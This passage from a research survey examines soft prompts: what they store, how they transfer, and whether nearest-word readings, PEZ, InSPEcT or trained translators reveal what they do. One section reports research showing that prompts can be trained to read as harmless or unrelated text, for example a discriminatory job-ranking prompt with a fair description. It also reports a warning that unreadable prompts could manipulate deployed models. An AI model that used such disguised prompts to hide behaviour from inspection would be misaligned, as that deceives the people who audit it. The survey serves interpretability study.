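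The cartridge's size also limits how far the result applies to other learned prompts. At two bytes per number, a 0.96-gigabyte cartridge holds about 480 million numbers, roughly 2,000 times as many as the five-position prefix that Li and Liang used for GPT-2 medium. The cartridge's ability to store patient records therefore does not show that a short prompt for sorting film reviews has stored anything similar.

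No one can read the facts in a cartridge from its trained keys and values. Eyuboglu and colleagues know what a cartridge contains because they chose the documents, and they check by asking the model questions. Someone given an unlabelled cartridge could also ask questions, but would first have to guess what to ask about.

### What similar prompts have in common

Researchers can learn something about what a learned prompt contains without translating it into words. If a prompt trained for one task also helps with another, the two tasks probably need some of the same information.

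In *SPoT*, Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) trained a prompt on one task and used it as the starting point for training a prompt on another. With T5-Base (220 million parameters), starting from a prompt trained on the GLUE tasks raised the average SuperGLUE score to 73.2. The paper reports this as a gain of 10.1 points over ordinary prompt tuning, but 3.5 of those points come from training for longer. Even starting from a prompt trained on plain web text helped a little. T5 had already seen text of this kind in pre-training, so the prompt can hardly have supplied new facts, and part of the benefit must come from a better starting point for training.

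Vu and colleagues then tried 160 pairs of source and target tasks. MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, was often a good source. Starting from the prompt learned on MNLI removed 58.9% of the error on CB, a much smaller dataset for the same kind of task. Choosing the best source for each of ten target tasks raised the average score from 74.7 to 80.7.

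To avoid trying every source, they compared the prompts themselves. They stopped training each prompt after 10,000 steps, averaged its 100 vectors, and computed the cosine between the averages, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Prompts for similar tasks formed groups, such as one for sentiment analysis and another for paraphrase detection.

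QNLI and SQuAD are an exception to the grouping. QNLI was made from SQuAD, so both datasets cover the same Wikipedia material, but QNLI requires a judgement about a pair of sentences instead of an answer from a passage. Their prompts were not close to each other, and Vu and colleagues infer that the prompts reflect the type of task more than the domain. This is only one pair of datasets, but it is a useful comparison because the subject matter stays the same while the task changes.

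Similarity between prompts predicted transfer only moderately well, with a statistically significant correlation with the benefit on four of the ten targets. For BoolQ, a prompt from MNLI removed 19% of the error, although its cosine similarity to the BoolQ prompt was only 0.4. Still, trying just the 15 most similar of the 48 source prompts kept about 90% of the possible gain.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, tested transfer more strictly by using prompts on new tasks with no further training. Across 17 tasks of six types, prompts usually worked on other tasks of the same type but often did no better than random vectors on tasks of other types. With T5-XXL, a prompt trained to judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews did better on laptop reviews than a prompt trained on the smaller set of laptop reviews. The restaurant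 prompt's success there evidently did not depend on anything it contained about food.

Su and colleagues also looked for the best way to measure how similar two prompts are. Besides comparing the prompts' vectors, they compared the neurons each prompt activates. A neuron here is one of the numbers computed in the middle of a feed-forward part, and it is active if that number is above zero. They gave the model each prompt without any text and listed the neurons in the top three layers at the position where the answer would appear, marking active ones 1 and the rest 0. They then computed the cosine between the two lists. If each prompt activated three neurons and two were the same, the similarity would be 2/3.

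The table shows two of their measures for pairs of T5-XXL prompts. The first joins all the vectors of a prompt end to end and takes the cosine:

| Measure | Same task, different training runs | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the joined vectors | 0.294 | 0.034 |
| Overlap of active neurons | 0.620 | 0.461 |

Even two prompts for the same task point in quite different directions, so their nearest words could easily differ too. Prompts for the same task activate more of the same neurons than prompts for different tasks do, although those also share many.

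Neuron overlap was the best predictor of transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for RoBERTa and 0.37 for T5-XXL. The best measure based on the prompt vectors reached 0.45 and 0.34. Su and colleagues conclude that a prompt works by stimulating abilities inside the model, and that researchers should study the model's response more than the vectors. The conclusion is plausible, but differences of 0.03 to 0.05 are weak evidence for it.

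Their experiments with moving prompts between models are more persuasive. They trained a small network to convert RoBERTa prompts into T5-XXL prompts. One version was trained to bring the converted MNLI prompt as close as possible to T5-XXL's own, and it reached 90.5% on MNLI but was no better than chance on related tasks. A second version was trained on T5-XXL's performance on MNLI instead. It scored slightly lower there, at 89.8%, but it also converted the prompt for SNLI, another dataset of the same type, well enough to reach 88.2%. For transfer to related tasks, a prompt's effect on the model was therefore more important than its closeness to the model's own prompt.

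Both transfer studies suggest that ordinary learned prompts mainly carry information about the kind of task. They can't rule out that a prompt also contains some facts about its domain, because similarity between two prompts doesn't show what they share.

### Testing for added knowledge

To show that a prompt has added knowledge, a researcher needs facts that the frozen model cannot already have, such as invented ones. The model should answer questions about them correctly with the prompt, but fail both without it and with a prompt trained on other material. Showing that a prompt elicits knowledge requires facts that the model learned in pre-training and that nobody could work out from the prompt's training data.

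*Probing via Prompting* (2022) includes a simple version of the first test. It assigned every distinct word a random part-of-speech label, so the model could not have learned the labels beforehand. The prompting method still labelled 74.5% of words correctly, compared with 94.3% for the real labels. Accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the model had random weights. A learned prompt can therefore pick up arbitrary associations, but it is much more accurate when it can build on what the model has learned about words.

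Zhong and colleagues ran the second test on BERT by splitting its facts into easy and hard ones. Their results suggest that soft prompts both add knowledge and draw out knowledge the model already has.

Of the studies in medicine and document storage, only *Cartridges* used facts the model could not have known, which concerned fictional patients. Its comparison of one cartridge with two is close to the control the first test needs, but it used public company reports instead of the fictional patients. A cleaner control would train a cartridge on one group of fictional patients and test it with questions about another group.

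Peng and colleagues and He and colleagues ran neither test, and neither transfer study included one. One would be fairly easy to add to the clinical tasks. A researcher could add an invented drug to the training notes, always with the same side effect, and then ask the model about the drug without showing it a note. If the model named the side effect with the learned prompt but not without it, the prompt would have supplied the invented medical fact.

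## Reading a learned prompt by its nearest words

Reading a prompt directly would be much quicker than testing it for added knowledge by running the model on carefully chosen facts. The simplest way to read a prompt is to replace each trained vector with the closest word in the vocabulary. Lester and colleagues did this with their T5 prompts and found groups of related words, including science words for BoolQ. Such a list is useful only if the words are related to what the prompt makes the model do.

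### Many vectors for one word

Nearest-word reading is a fixed rule for turning a soft prompt into text. It takes a prompt vector p, computes its dot product with the embedding e of every token w in the vocabulary, and picks the token with the highest result:

word(p) = the token w with the largest e_w · p

Some researchers use straight-line distance or cosine instead.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "good" with the embedding (1, 0) and "bad" with the embedding (0, 1). The dot product of a vector (x, y) with "good" is x, and with "bad" it is y, so the nearest word by this measure is "good" whenever x is larger than y. The vectors (0.6, 0.5), (3, −2) and (100, 99) all have "good" as their nearest word, although a model could respond to them very differently.

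The three rules give the same word here because both embeddings have the same length, but they can give different words when the lengths differ. If the embedding of "bad" were (3, 3), its dot product with the embedding of "good", (1, 0), would be 3, while the dot product of "good" with itself would be 1. The dot-product rule would then match the embedding of "good" to the word "bad".

This reading loses much more information in a real model. A vector in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, and the reading reduces them to the closest of about 50,000 tokens.

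Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, prove that under any ordinary measure of distance, each word is the nearest word to infinitely many vectors. These include every vector inside a ball centered on the word's embedding, with a radius of half the distance to the nearest other word. In the example, the two words are about 1.41 apart, so every vector within 0.71 of "good", at (1, 0), is closer to "good" than to "bad". The paper also tests by experiment whether such vectors can make a model do something unrelated to their nearest word, which the proof does not show.

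### Prompts that spell out unrelated text

Their hypothesis, which they call prompt waywardness, is about every possible text. For a given model, task and prompt length, they propose that there is a small number Δ such that, for any text of that length, some soft prompt meets two conditions:

1. Its loss on the test data is within Δ of the loss of the best soft prompt.
2. Its nearest words are exactly that text.

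The hypothesis does not define "small", so the experiments mainly measure how large the gap is.

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a term to the usual training loss:

new loss = task loss + γ × ‖P − E(t)‖² / L

P is the soft prompt, t the target text, E(t) the embeddings of the text's tokens, and L the number of tokens. The added term grows as the prompt vectors move away from the target text, and γ sets its weight relative to the task. Most experiments used γ = 0.01.

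They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews into two grades (SST-2) or five (SST-5), the topic of news items (AGNews), sentences as subjective or objective (Subj), and questions by the type of answer they require (TREC). The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks; 32 were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text for language models.

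For each task and text, Khashabi and colleagues trained one prompt with the distance term and one without it, starting both from the embeddings of the target text. They repeated this three times. Word overlap in the table is the F1 score between the prompt's nearest words and the target text. The last column comes from a separate control with true descriptions of the task.

| Task | Accuracy without distance term | Accuracy with it | Relative loss | Word overlap | Relative loss, true descriptions |
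|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| AGNews | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8% | 97.4% | 1.4% |
| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3% | 86.1% | 0.5% |

On four of the five tasks, the prompts reproduced at least 94% of the target text and lost no more than 2% of their accuracy. On the fifth, TREC, the overlap was lower and the loss slightly larger. Khashabi and colleagues suggest this is because TREC is a hard task for prompt tuning.

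The nearest words to one AGNews prompt were, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet the prompt still sorted 89.2% of the news items correctly. The nearest words to one SST-5 prompt formed a line of code that keeps a number within a range, and that prompt's accuracy was 50.5%, about the average for the task.

Where a prompt did not match its target text exactly, the wrong words were sometimes more closely related to the task than the rest of the text. One SST-5 prompt had "terrible", which is one of the SST-5 labels, in place of "passive" in a sentence about "passive sheep". Another had "terrible" in the middle of the line of code. An AGNews prompt had "Category", which suits a sorting task, where the instruction had "and". Both prompts with "terrible" were also more accurate than the ones that matched their target exactly. But other wrong words, such as "Messi"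 and "GoPro", have no obvious link to the task, and all of these come from only a few published examples.

### Size, length and true descriptions

Larger models lost less accuracy when a prompt was trained so that its nearest words formed unrelated text. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 0.5% to 0.7% with the two middle sizes, and 0.2% with the largest (1.5 billion).

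Very short prompts were the hardest to disguise. With four tokens, overlap with the target text stayed below 60%, but with about 14 or more, it was close to 100% with little loss of accuracy. Most soft prompts in practice have 20 or more vectors, so they are long enough to disguise.

Khashabi and colleagues then tested whether a target text that correctly describes the task works better than an irrelevant one. They wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained prompts towards them. The average loss was 1.6%, compared with about 1.5% for the irrelevant texts. They conclude that soft prompts do not relate to the task they solve.

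That conclusion goes further than the data support. The average loss for true descriptions depends heavily on Subj, and without it the loss would be about 1%. True descriptions reduced accuracy less than irrelevant text on SST-5 and TREC but more on the other three tasks, which looks more like noise than proof that meaning is irrelevant. Averaged over the five tasks, instructions for other tasks reduced accuracy by about 2.2% and random sentences by about 0.6%. The nearby text may have some influence, and a wrong instruction may interfere more than a sentence with no instruction. But all of these losses are small, and an observer could not use them to tell a true reading from a false one.

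### How a small shift can change the task

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness by noting that each word is surrounded by a region of vectors, and that a soft prompt enters the model before the first layer, so every layer can amplify a small difference between two vectors in that region. They cite theoretical work showing that deeper networks can compute more complicated functions of their input, and their own result that larger models are more wayward.

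The size result fits this explanation but does not show that depth is the cause. The larger GPT-2 models have longer embeddings as well as more layers, and the extra dimensions give a prompt more directions to move in without leaving a word's region.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, show more directly what happens inside a model. Using eight example pictures per object, they trained single vectors to stand for 40 objects in three systems that combine text and images: Stable Diffusion 2.1 (which generates pictures from text), OWL-v2 (which finds objects in pictures) and a version of CLIP (which classifies pictures). Each vector started at the embedding of one of ten anchor words, and training kept it within a fixed distance of that word. They used four distance limits, which gave 3 × 40 × 10 × 4 = 4,800 vectors.

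Performance stopped improving once a vector could move half the distance from its anchor to the nearest other word. Within that radius, which is the one in Khashabi and colleagues' proof, the vector's nearest word is still its anchor. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Vectors with an unrelated anchor did as well as vectors anchored at the object's own name.

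Trabucco and colleagues also cut off Stable Diffusion's text encoder after different numbers of layers. With a vector trained to mean "sombrero" but anchored at "strawberry", the early layers alone produced pictures of strawberries. The picture became a sombrero only when the encoder also used later layers, up to all 24. In this system, the nearest word matched what the early layers computed but not what the whole model did.

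They compare the trained vectors to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an input makes a model misclassify it. Moving vectors between models further supported this comparison. They fitted a linear map from one model's embeddings to another's, using more than 40,000 words the models shared. The embeddings of real words worked nearly as well after the move, but the trained vectors lost much of their performance. Evidently, the trained vectors depend on details of one model in a way that the embeddings of real words do not.

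### A harmless reading of a harmful prompt

Khashabi and colleagues use their results to warn that a soft prompt's nearest words could hide harmful behavior. For example, a company might sell a soft prompt that makes a language model rank job applications. The prompt might discriminate against a minority group even though its nearest words give a fair description of the job. A customer who reads that description and tests the prompt on a few applications, none of them from that group, could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

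This scenario is possible if misleading prompts exist and someone can find them. The experiments establish both for GPT-2, since finding one took 2,000 training steps. A customer therefore cannot rely on nearest words to check a prompt from someone who might want to deceive them. The experiments showed that nearest words can hide an ordinary classification task, but they did not include training a harmful prompt. It is a natural extrapolation that nearest words can also hide discrimination within a task.

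*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar warning, that people could use uninterpretable soft prompts to manipulate deployed models. This concern applies even if nobody is misled by a false reading of the prompt, because a prompt that nobody can read is already hard to inspect.

### What ordinary training produces

Khashabi and colleagues started their prompts at the target text and pulled them towards it. Trabucco and colleagues started theirs at an anchor word and kept the vectors nearby. Neither experiment shows where a developer's own prompt would end up without this steering, or how often its nearest words would mislead the developer.

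Reading a prompt by its nearest words can also fail in a different way when the prompt is trained only to perform a task, because those words can be unrelated to the task. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a four-vector prompt for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The prompt was trained to imitate the effect of the instruction "Be concise", and it closed 97% of the gap between the model's output with and without the instruction. A correct reading would be something like "concise", but the nearest words were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) likewise reports that the nearest word does not show what a vector has learned.

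In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple trained prompts of ten vectors each to make a small model add or multiply numbers. Apart from the learned prompt, the model received only the numbers. With four of these prompts, two for each operation, it gave the exact answer 86% to 100% of the time. The nearest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol, so a person reading the prompts this way could not tell which were for addition and which were for multiplication.

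This kind of gibberish is less likely to mislead readers than fluent false text, because they can see that the method has failed. A list of loosely related words, like the one for BoolQ, is harder to judge because it looks meaningful.

### Where soft prompts lie

Bailey and colleagues attribute the failure to where soft prompts lie in the embedding space. They found that soft prompts occupy different regions from natural language, so comparing them with words may be misleading. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) summarises this finding by saying that soft prompts are out of distribution relative to the vocabulary's embeddings.

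*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) examined speech adapters, networks that turn a recording into a soft prompt for a language model. The median cosine between one of these vectors and its nearest token was 0.11 to 0.14, depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a real token and its nearest neighbour. The soft prompts differed from tokens in direction but generally not in length. Although these vectors come from speech rather than a task, their cosines are close to the 0.09 for the "Be concise" prompt.

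When a vector is almost at right angles to every word's vector, the nearest word is hardly nearer than thousands of others. In the two-word example, this would be like reading (−5, −5.1) as "good" because −5 is slightly larger than −5.1.

This is consistent with Khashabi and colleagues, because good prompts can exist close to any text even if training usually finds prompts elsewhere. Moving a prompt closer to real words would not make it readable either. The arithmetic prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the musical symbol, which is close, but the symbol still meant nothing. *Are All Models Multimodal?* also used linear maps to move speech prompts from one language model to another. Some maps placed the vectors about as close to tokens as real tokens are to each other, but the second model still could not decode the speech.

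The starting values often decide where a prompt ends up. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw this in a grammar prompt that stayed at the placeholder token where it started. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* found the same in a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both images and text. Its prompts were trained on ten examples to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs. Each prompt had one to three vectors that started as the embedding of a space character, and after training their nearest text tokens were still close to that embedding.

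### Using the nearest words as a prompt

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also replaced the soft prompt with its nearest text tokens and measured detection on nine image datasets. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was 8.9 without a soft prompt, 13.1 with the trained prompt and 9.9 with its nearest tokens.

On six datasets, the nearest tokens kept about a third of the trained prompt's gain. On two, they did worse than no prompt, and on the last, every method scored about zero. These numbers do not support the claim in the paper's main text that substituting the nearest tokens keeps most of the adaptation.

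Even a third is more than one would expect from tokens close to a blank space. The nearest tokens may capture something useful, or the improvement might come from inserting any extra token between the picture and the question. A control with the original space character would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the tokens don't provide a description that a person could learn from.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, state that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest words loses all of its advantage. They suggest this is partly because tokens are spread thinly in a high-dimensional space, so the nearest one is usually far from the learned vector. They also suggest that because the model has seen only real tokens in training, it may behave erratically between them.

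### Searching with real words

If nearest words fail to explain a soft prompt because its vectors lie between words, one remedy is to train the prompt so that it ends at real words. Rounding the prompt to its nearest words only after training doesn't work, as the substitution tests show. Rounding after every training step often fails too, because a small step rarely moves a vector more than halfway to another word, so rounding returns it to the same word.

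Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solve this with an algorithm they call PEZ. It keeps a soft prompt P in the background but always measures the loss at the nearest words, Proj(P). Each step has three parts:

1. Find the words nearest to the current vectors.
2. Run the model with those words and compute the gradient of the loss at their embeddings.
3. Apply that gradient to P, without rounding P itself.

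As a formula, with α for the learning rate,

P_new = P − α × ∇L(Proj(P))

In the two-word example, suppose that P starts at "good", (1, 0), that the gradient there is (2, −2), and that α is 0.1. Each step subtracts (0.2, −0.2), so P moves to (0.8, 0.2), then (0.6, 0.4), then (0.4, 0.6), where the nearest word changes to "bad". The small steps add up because PEZ keeps the unrounded P between steps. If it rounded P after every step, (0.8, 0.2) would go back to (1, 0) each time and the search would never leave "good".

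At the end, PEZ discards P and outputs the nearest words as the prompt, so waywardness is impossible. Unlike AutoPrompt, PEZ doesn't need to run the model separately on each candidate word.

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ mainly on pictures. They searched for eight tokens that CLIP would match to a given picture, gave the tokens to Stable Diffusion, and measured how similar the new picture was to the original. On pictures from the web, PEZ scored 0.697 for similarity. CLIP Interrogator, which uses a captioning model, a large bank of keywords and up to 77 tokens, scored 0.707. An eight-vector soft prompt scored 0.408, although Stable Diffusion and CLIP use the same text encoder. Like the results of Trabucco and colleagues, this suggests that real words carry over to a different use much better than soft vectors do.

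PEZ prompts are made of actual vocabulary tokens, so their text is exactly what the model receives, but they are still hard to read. They mix real words with fragments and emojis. A prompt for a picture of a campfire under the stars included "milkyway" and "campfire", so a person could guess the subject, but nobody would describe the picture that way.

### Rewarding readable prompts

Patel and colleagues treat faithfulness and readability, which they call scrutability, as two separate requirements. They propose three measures of faithfulness, each of which is better when lower:

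- The distance measure is the average squared distance between each prompt vector and its nearest word.
- The output measure is the average squared difference between the scores that the model gives to possible output tokens with the soft prompt and with its nearest words.
- The performance measure is the difference in loss or accuracy on the task between the soft prompt and its nearest words.

The first measure, distance, is unreliable. Khashabi and colleagues trained their prompts to lie close to irrelevant text, so those prompts would score well on distance even though their readings were wrong. They would score badly on the other two measures if the irrelevant text failed to make the model do the task. Comparing outputs is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two prompts can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

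For scrutability, Patel and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, here GPT2-XL:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎) )

If GPT2-XL gave every word of a prompt a probability of 1 in 100, its perplexity would be 100. Ordinary sentences have lower perplexity than random strings of words. Patel and colleagues proposed adding perplexity, weighted by λ, to the training loss so that training would favour prompts that are effective and natural.

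They first tried plain PEZ with T5-small on BoolQ. The best soft prompts reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as using no prompt. They took this as a failure of PEZ and never added the perplexity term to it. But about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model would score 62% by always answering "yes" and 38% by always answering "no". The soft prompts may have only taught the model to always answer "yes", so the comparison is weak evidence about PEZ.

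The nearest words of the 100-vector BoolQ prompts fit the suspicion that the model always answered "yes". They are mostly Romanian words, such as those for "subscription" and "make-up", but "yes" appears many times and is the only English word that recurs. Science words, which Lester and colleagues found for the same dataset, are not a theme here. If the model did always answer "yes", that word was a fair reading of the prompt, though it may have been there from the start of training.

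### The trade-off on film reviews

The main result comes from RLPrompt, an earlier method that trains a small network on top of a frozen language model to write prompts. The network gets a reward when its prompt makes a second model do well on the task. Patel and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to the reward and searched for prompts that make DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, classify film reviews from SST-2:

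| Prompt length | Reward | Accuracy | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accuracy only | 0.81 | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| 5 | Accuracy with a perplexity penalty | 0.71 | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| 5 | Perplexity only | 0.50 | "Site Style Set Style :" |
| 15 | Accuracy only | 0.78 | "Platform Offline Remote Student Station ..." |
| 15 | Accuracy with a perplexity penalty | 0.69 | "Site Site Site Manager Manager ..." |
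| 15 | Perplexity only | 0.50 | "Options Info Info Info ..." |

The penalty lowered accuracy by about ten points, and the prompts still did not describe the task. They used more common English words, oddly often about computers, but these had nothing to do with films or opinions and changed from one stage of training to the next. The last word of the five-word prompts may be an exception. "Profoundly" and "absolutely" both lead naturally to an adjective, which would help if the model's next word rates the film.

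The repetitions show why perplexity is a poor measure of readability. After "Manager Manager Manager", another "Manager" is easy to predict, so repeating a word lowers perplexity without adding meaning. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be flawed. Even a sentence that is easy to read can be about the wrong subject.

When the task was rewriting Yelp reviews in a different style, the penalty reduced the content-preservation score by only about 10%. Some of the words also became more relevant, with "description" replacing fragments such as "Ggrated". The individual words were easier to understand, but the prompts were still not instructions. With a penalty weight of 1, the task no longer affected the search.

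Patel and colleagues call the trade-off between readability and performance fundamental. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites their work as evidence that optimising soft prompts for interpretability often reduces performance. But RLPrompt searches only among real words, so the SST-2 result does not involve soft prompts. It shows that one search method, with one imperfect measure of readability, found worse prompts for a very small model.

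DistilGPT2 also follows written instructions poorly, so a clear description of the task might not have worked even if the search had found one. With a model that follows instructions well, "Decide whether this review is positive or negative" is readable and effective, so the trade-off could largely disappear for a task this simple.

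## Decoding a learned prompt into a task description

Wen et al. and Patel et al. searched for prompts made of real words. A language model can instead describe the soft prompt as it is. The description can be any length, rather than one word per vector. The model can also run the prompt through several layers before describing it. This should help, because Trabucco et al. found that a vector's nearest word matched only what the early layers computed.

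In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) used a method they call InSPEcT to have a frozen model describe its own soft prompts. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text.

### Copying a prompt into a second run

InSPEcT relies on a technique from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). The technique copies a vector that a model has computed while processing one text into the model's run on a second text, which leads the model to put the vector's content into words. When the vectors came from the last token of "Alexander the Great", those from the earliest layers led the model to write about Great Britain, slightly later ones about the Great Depression, and still later ones about Alexander.

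For a soft prompt of n vectors, InSPEcT has four steps:

1. The model processes the soft prompt, and a program saves the n vectors at some layer ℓ. Call them p₁ to pₙ.
2. The program starts a second run on a "target prompt". This lists a few descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the political leaning of a text or author: left or right", and ends with the letter x repeated n times.
3. At some layer m of the second run, the program replaces the vector at the i-th x with pᵢ.
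4. The model continues the text. Everything before the x's is a list of task descriptions, so the likely continuation is another one.

Ramati and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B-Chat, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct with the same five classification tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. They left TREC out of the results because its prompts had low accuracy and poor descriptions. For each task they trained 12 prompts, three at each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies during training to compare weak and strong versions of the same prompt. They decoded every copy with three target prompts.

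They scored the descriptions in two ways. Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, so "good, neutral, or bad" scores 3/5 for SST-5, whose labels are "terrible", "bad", "neutral", "good" and "great". The other score uses ROUGE-1 to compare the description with eight to ten correct descriptions of the task, counting only the best match and ignoring common words such as "the".

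The best descriptions contained every label and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. One 14-vector prompt for SST-2 gave the correct description "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions were better for prompts that were longer or more accurate on the task. Ramati and colleagues suggest that length helps because a longer prompt has fewer features in each vector. With the two LLaMA3 models, description quality dipped slightly at the highest accuracies, probably because of the seven-vector prompts.

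Both scores are lenient. Class Rate does not penalise wrong labels, so a long list of news topics gets full marks for AGNews. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and their ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66. But of the 36 descriptions with a ROUGE-1 score above 0.8, half received a rating of 2 and only four received a 4.

A description can also leave out something the prompt does. For SST-5, many descriptions listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With the prompts behind those descriptions, the model still answered "terrible" for 43.1% of the terrible reviews, though it confused 50.1% of them with the neighbouring label, "bad". This counts against Ramati and colleagues' suggestion that these prompts may not have learned the full range of labels, which would explain their accuracy of only 50% to 60%.

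### Where the words come from

The model that writes the description can already describe sentiment tasks, so it could produce a plausible description even if it used little information from the prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the copied vector can add information that the vector did not contain.

The example tasks in the target prompt are another possible source. To rule them out, Ramati and colleagues tried an empty target prompt and the nonsense text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". With the empty target prompt, a soft prompt for AGNews produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports! Politics!", which includes all four of the task's labels, and more in the same style. With the nonsense text, a soft prompt for SST-2 produced a sentence about a prison film that received positive reviews from critics. Neither target prompt mentions news or films,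 so the soft prompts must have supplied the subject. The outputs were too irregular to score automatically, and the evidence is nine samples, each from a different pair of layers.

The control does not show how much the model filled in by itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with invented people. They trained a model on biographies that gave each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, then had a second model describe the first one's internal vectors. When the second model had not been trained on the biographies, it got every attribute wrong, although the first model had learned them. They then reversed the setup, so that only the describing model had been trained on the biographies. Any correct answer had to come from that model or from guessing, but Patchscopes still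 got 24% to 50% right, depending on the attribute. The copied vectors apparently carried the person's name, and the describing model supplied the rest.

The same could happen with a soft prompt. If the vectors convey "sports" and "business", a language model can fill in the other categories, "world" and "technology". Many AGNews descriptions also include "entertainment" or "politics", and many SST-2 descriptions include "neutral". None of these is a label in its task, so the model probably added them from its general knowledge of such tasks. It may have added some of the correct labels the same way.

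### Shortcuts in SNLI

Ramati and colleagues also tried to find out how a prompt solves its task, using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and their habits left clues to the right label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier could label about 67% of the pairs correctly using only the second sentence. Negation, for example, was closely associated with particular labels.

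A soft prompt trained on SNLI might pick up these shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts of 14 vectors and saved each one over eight passes through the data. This time the target prompt asked, "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", followed by the x's. They then counted three groups of words in the answers:

- "Biased" words, which were the five most strongly tied to each label according to Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*.
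- The ten most common words across all the answers, apart from function words, digits and words in the target prompt.
- Ten words drawn at random from the answers.

Compared with the answers for untrained prompts, the biased words became more frequent early in training, while the other two groups became rarer.

The next test was whether the biased words predicted biased behaviour. For example, "outside" is tied to the label for "follows". If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" really have that label and the model chooses it for 70% of them, the bias is 5 percentage points. The model's bias towards the matching label was generally positive when a biased word appeared in a prompt's description, and centred on zero when the word was absent. A statistical test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about 1 in 30 billion.

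That figure overstates the certainty because all the data points come from ten prompts and are not independent. Training time could also explain the link. A prompt trained for longer may elicit more SNLI vocabulary and rely more on shortcuts, even if the words in its description don't reflect the particular shortcuts it uses. Comparing prompts at the same stage of training would help separate the two explanations.

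A causal test would be more convincing, but Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one. The test would involve editing a description, turning the edited text back into a soft prompt, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If deleting "outside" from a description produced a soft prompt that no longer favoured "follows" for sentences containing "outside", the description would have identified a real cause.

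### Training a translator

InSPEcT relies on a frozen model already being able to describe its own soft prompts. Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to describe soft prompts. They needed many soft prompts, each paired with a correct description. Because each soft prompt must be trained on its own dataset, they built two "datasets of datasets".

The first has 5,500 small classification datasets. For each one, a language model generated five related labels, such as "music, films, books, art, software", and 100 sentences per label. The description to learn is the list of labels. The second is more varied and comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. After filtering, it has 539 training tasks and 96 test tasks, with 500 examples each. The description to learn is the written instruction, and the researchers added ten paraphrases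 of each to reduce overfitting.

The researchers trained a 20-vector soft prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset. The translator is a copy of the same model, adapted with LoRA. It takes the soft prompt as input, and training on the pairs raises the probability it gives each token of the correct description. The researchers trained one translator for each collection and tested it on soft prompts from datasets it had not seen.

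On the classification data, the translator's output contained 80% of the correct labels on average (recall). Its F1 score was lower, at 0.68, because it often added wrong labels. For a dataset about instruments, it wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo". The first five are correct, so recall is 5/5, precision is 5/8 and F1 is 0.77.

These scores probably exaggerate how much information the translator gets from the soft prompt. The labels in each dataset are closely related by design, so a translator that detects only "piano" and "violin" could guess "guitar", "flute" and "drum". One could measure the effect by giving a language model one or two of the labels and counting how many of the others it guesses. The translator still needs some information from the soft prompt, because nothing else in its input indicates that the dataset is about instruments.

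### Why InSPEcT failed on the same data

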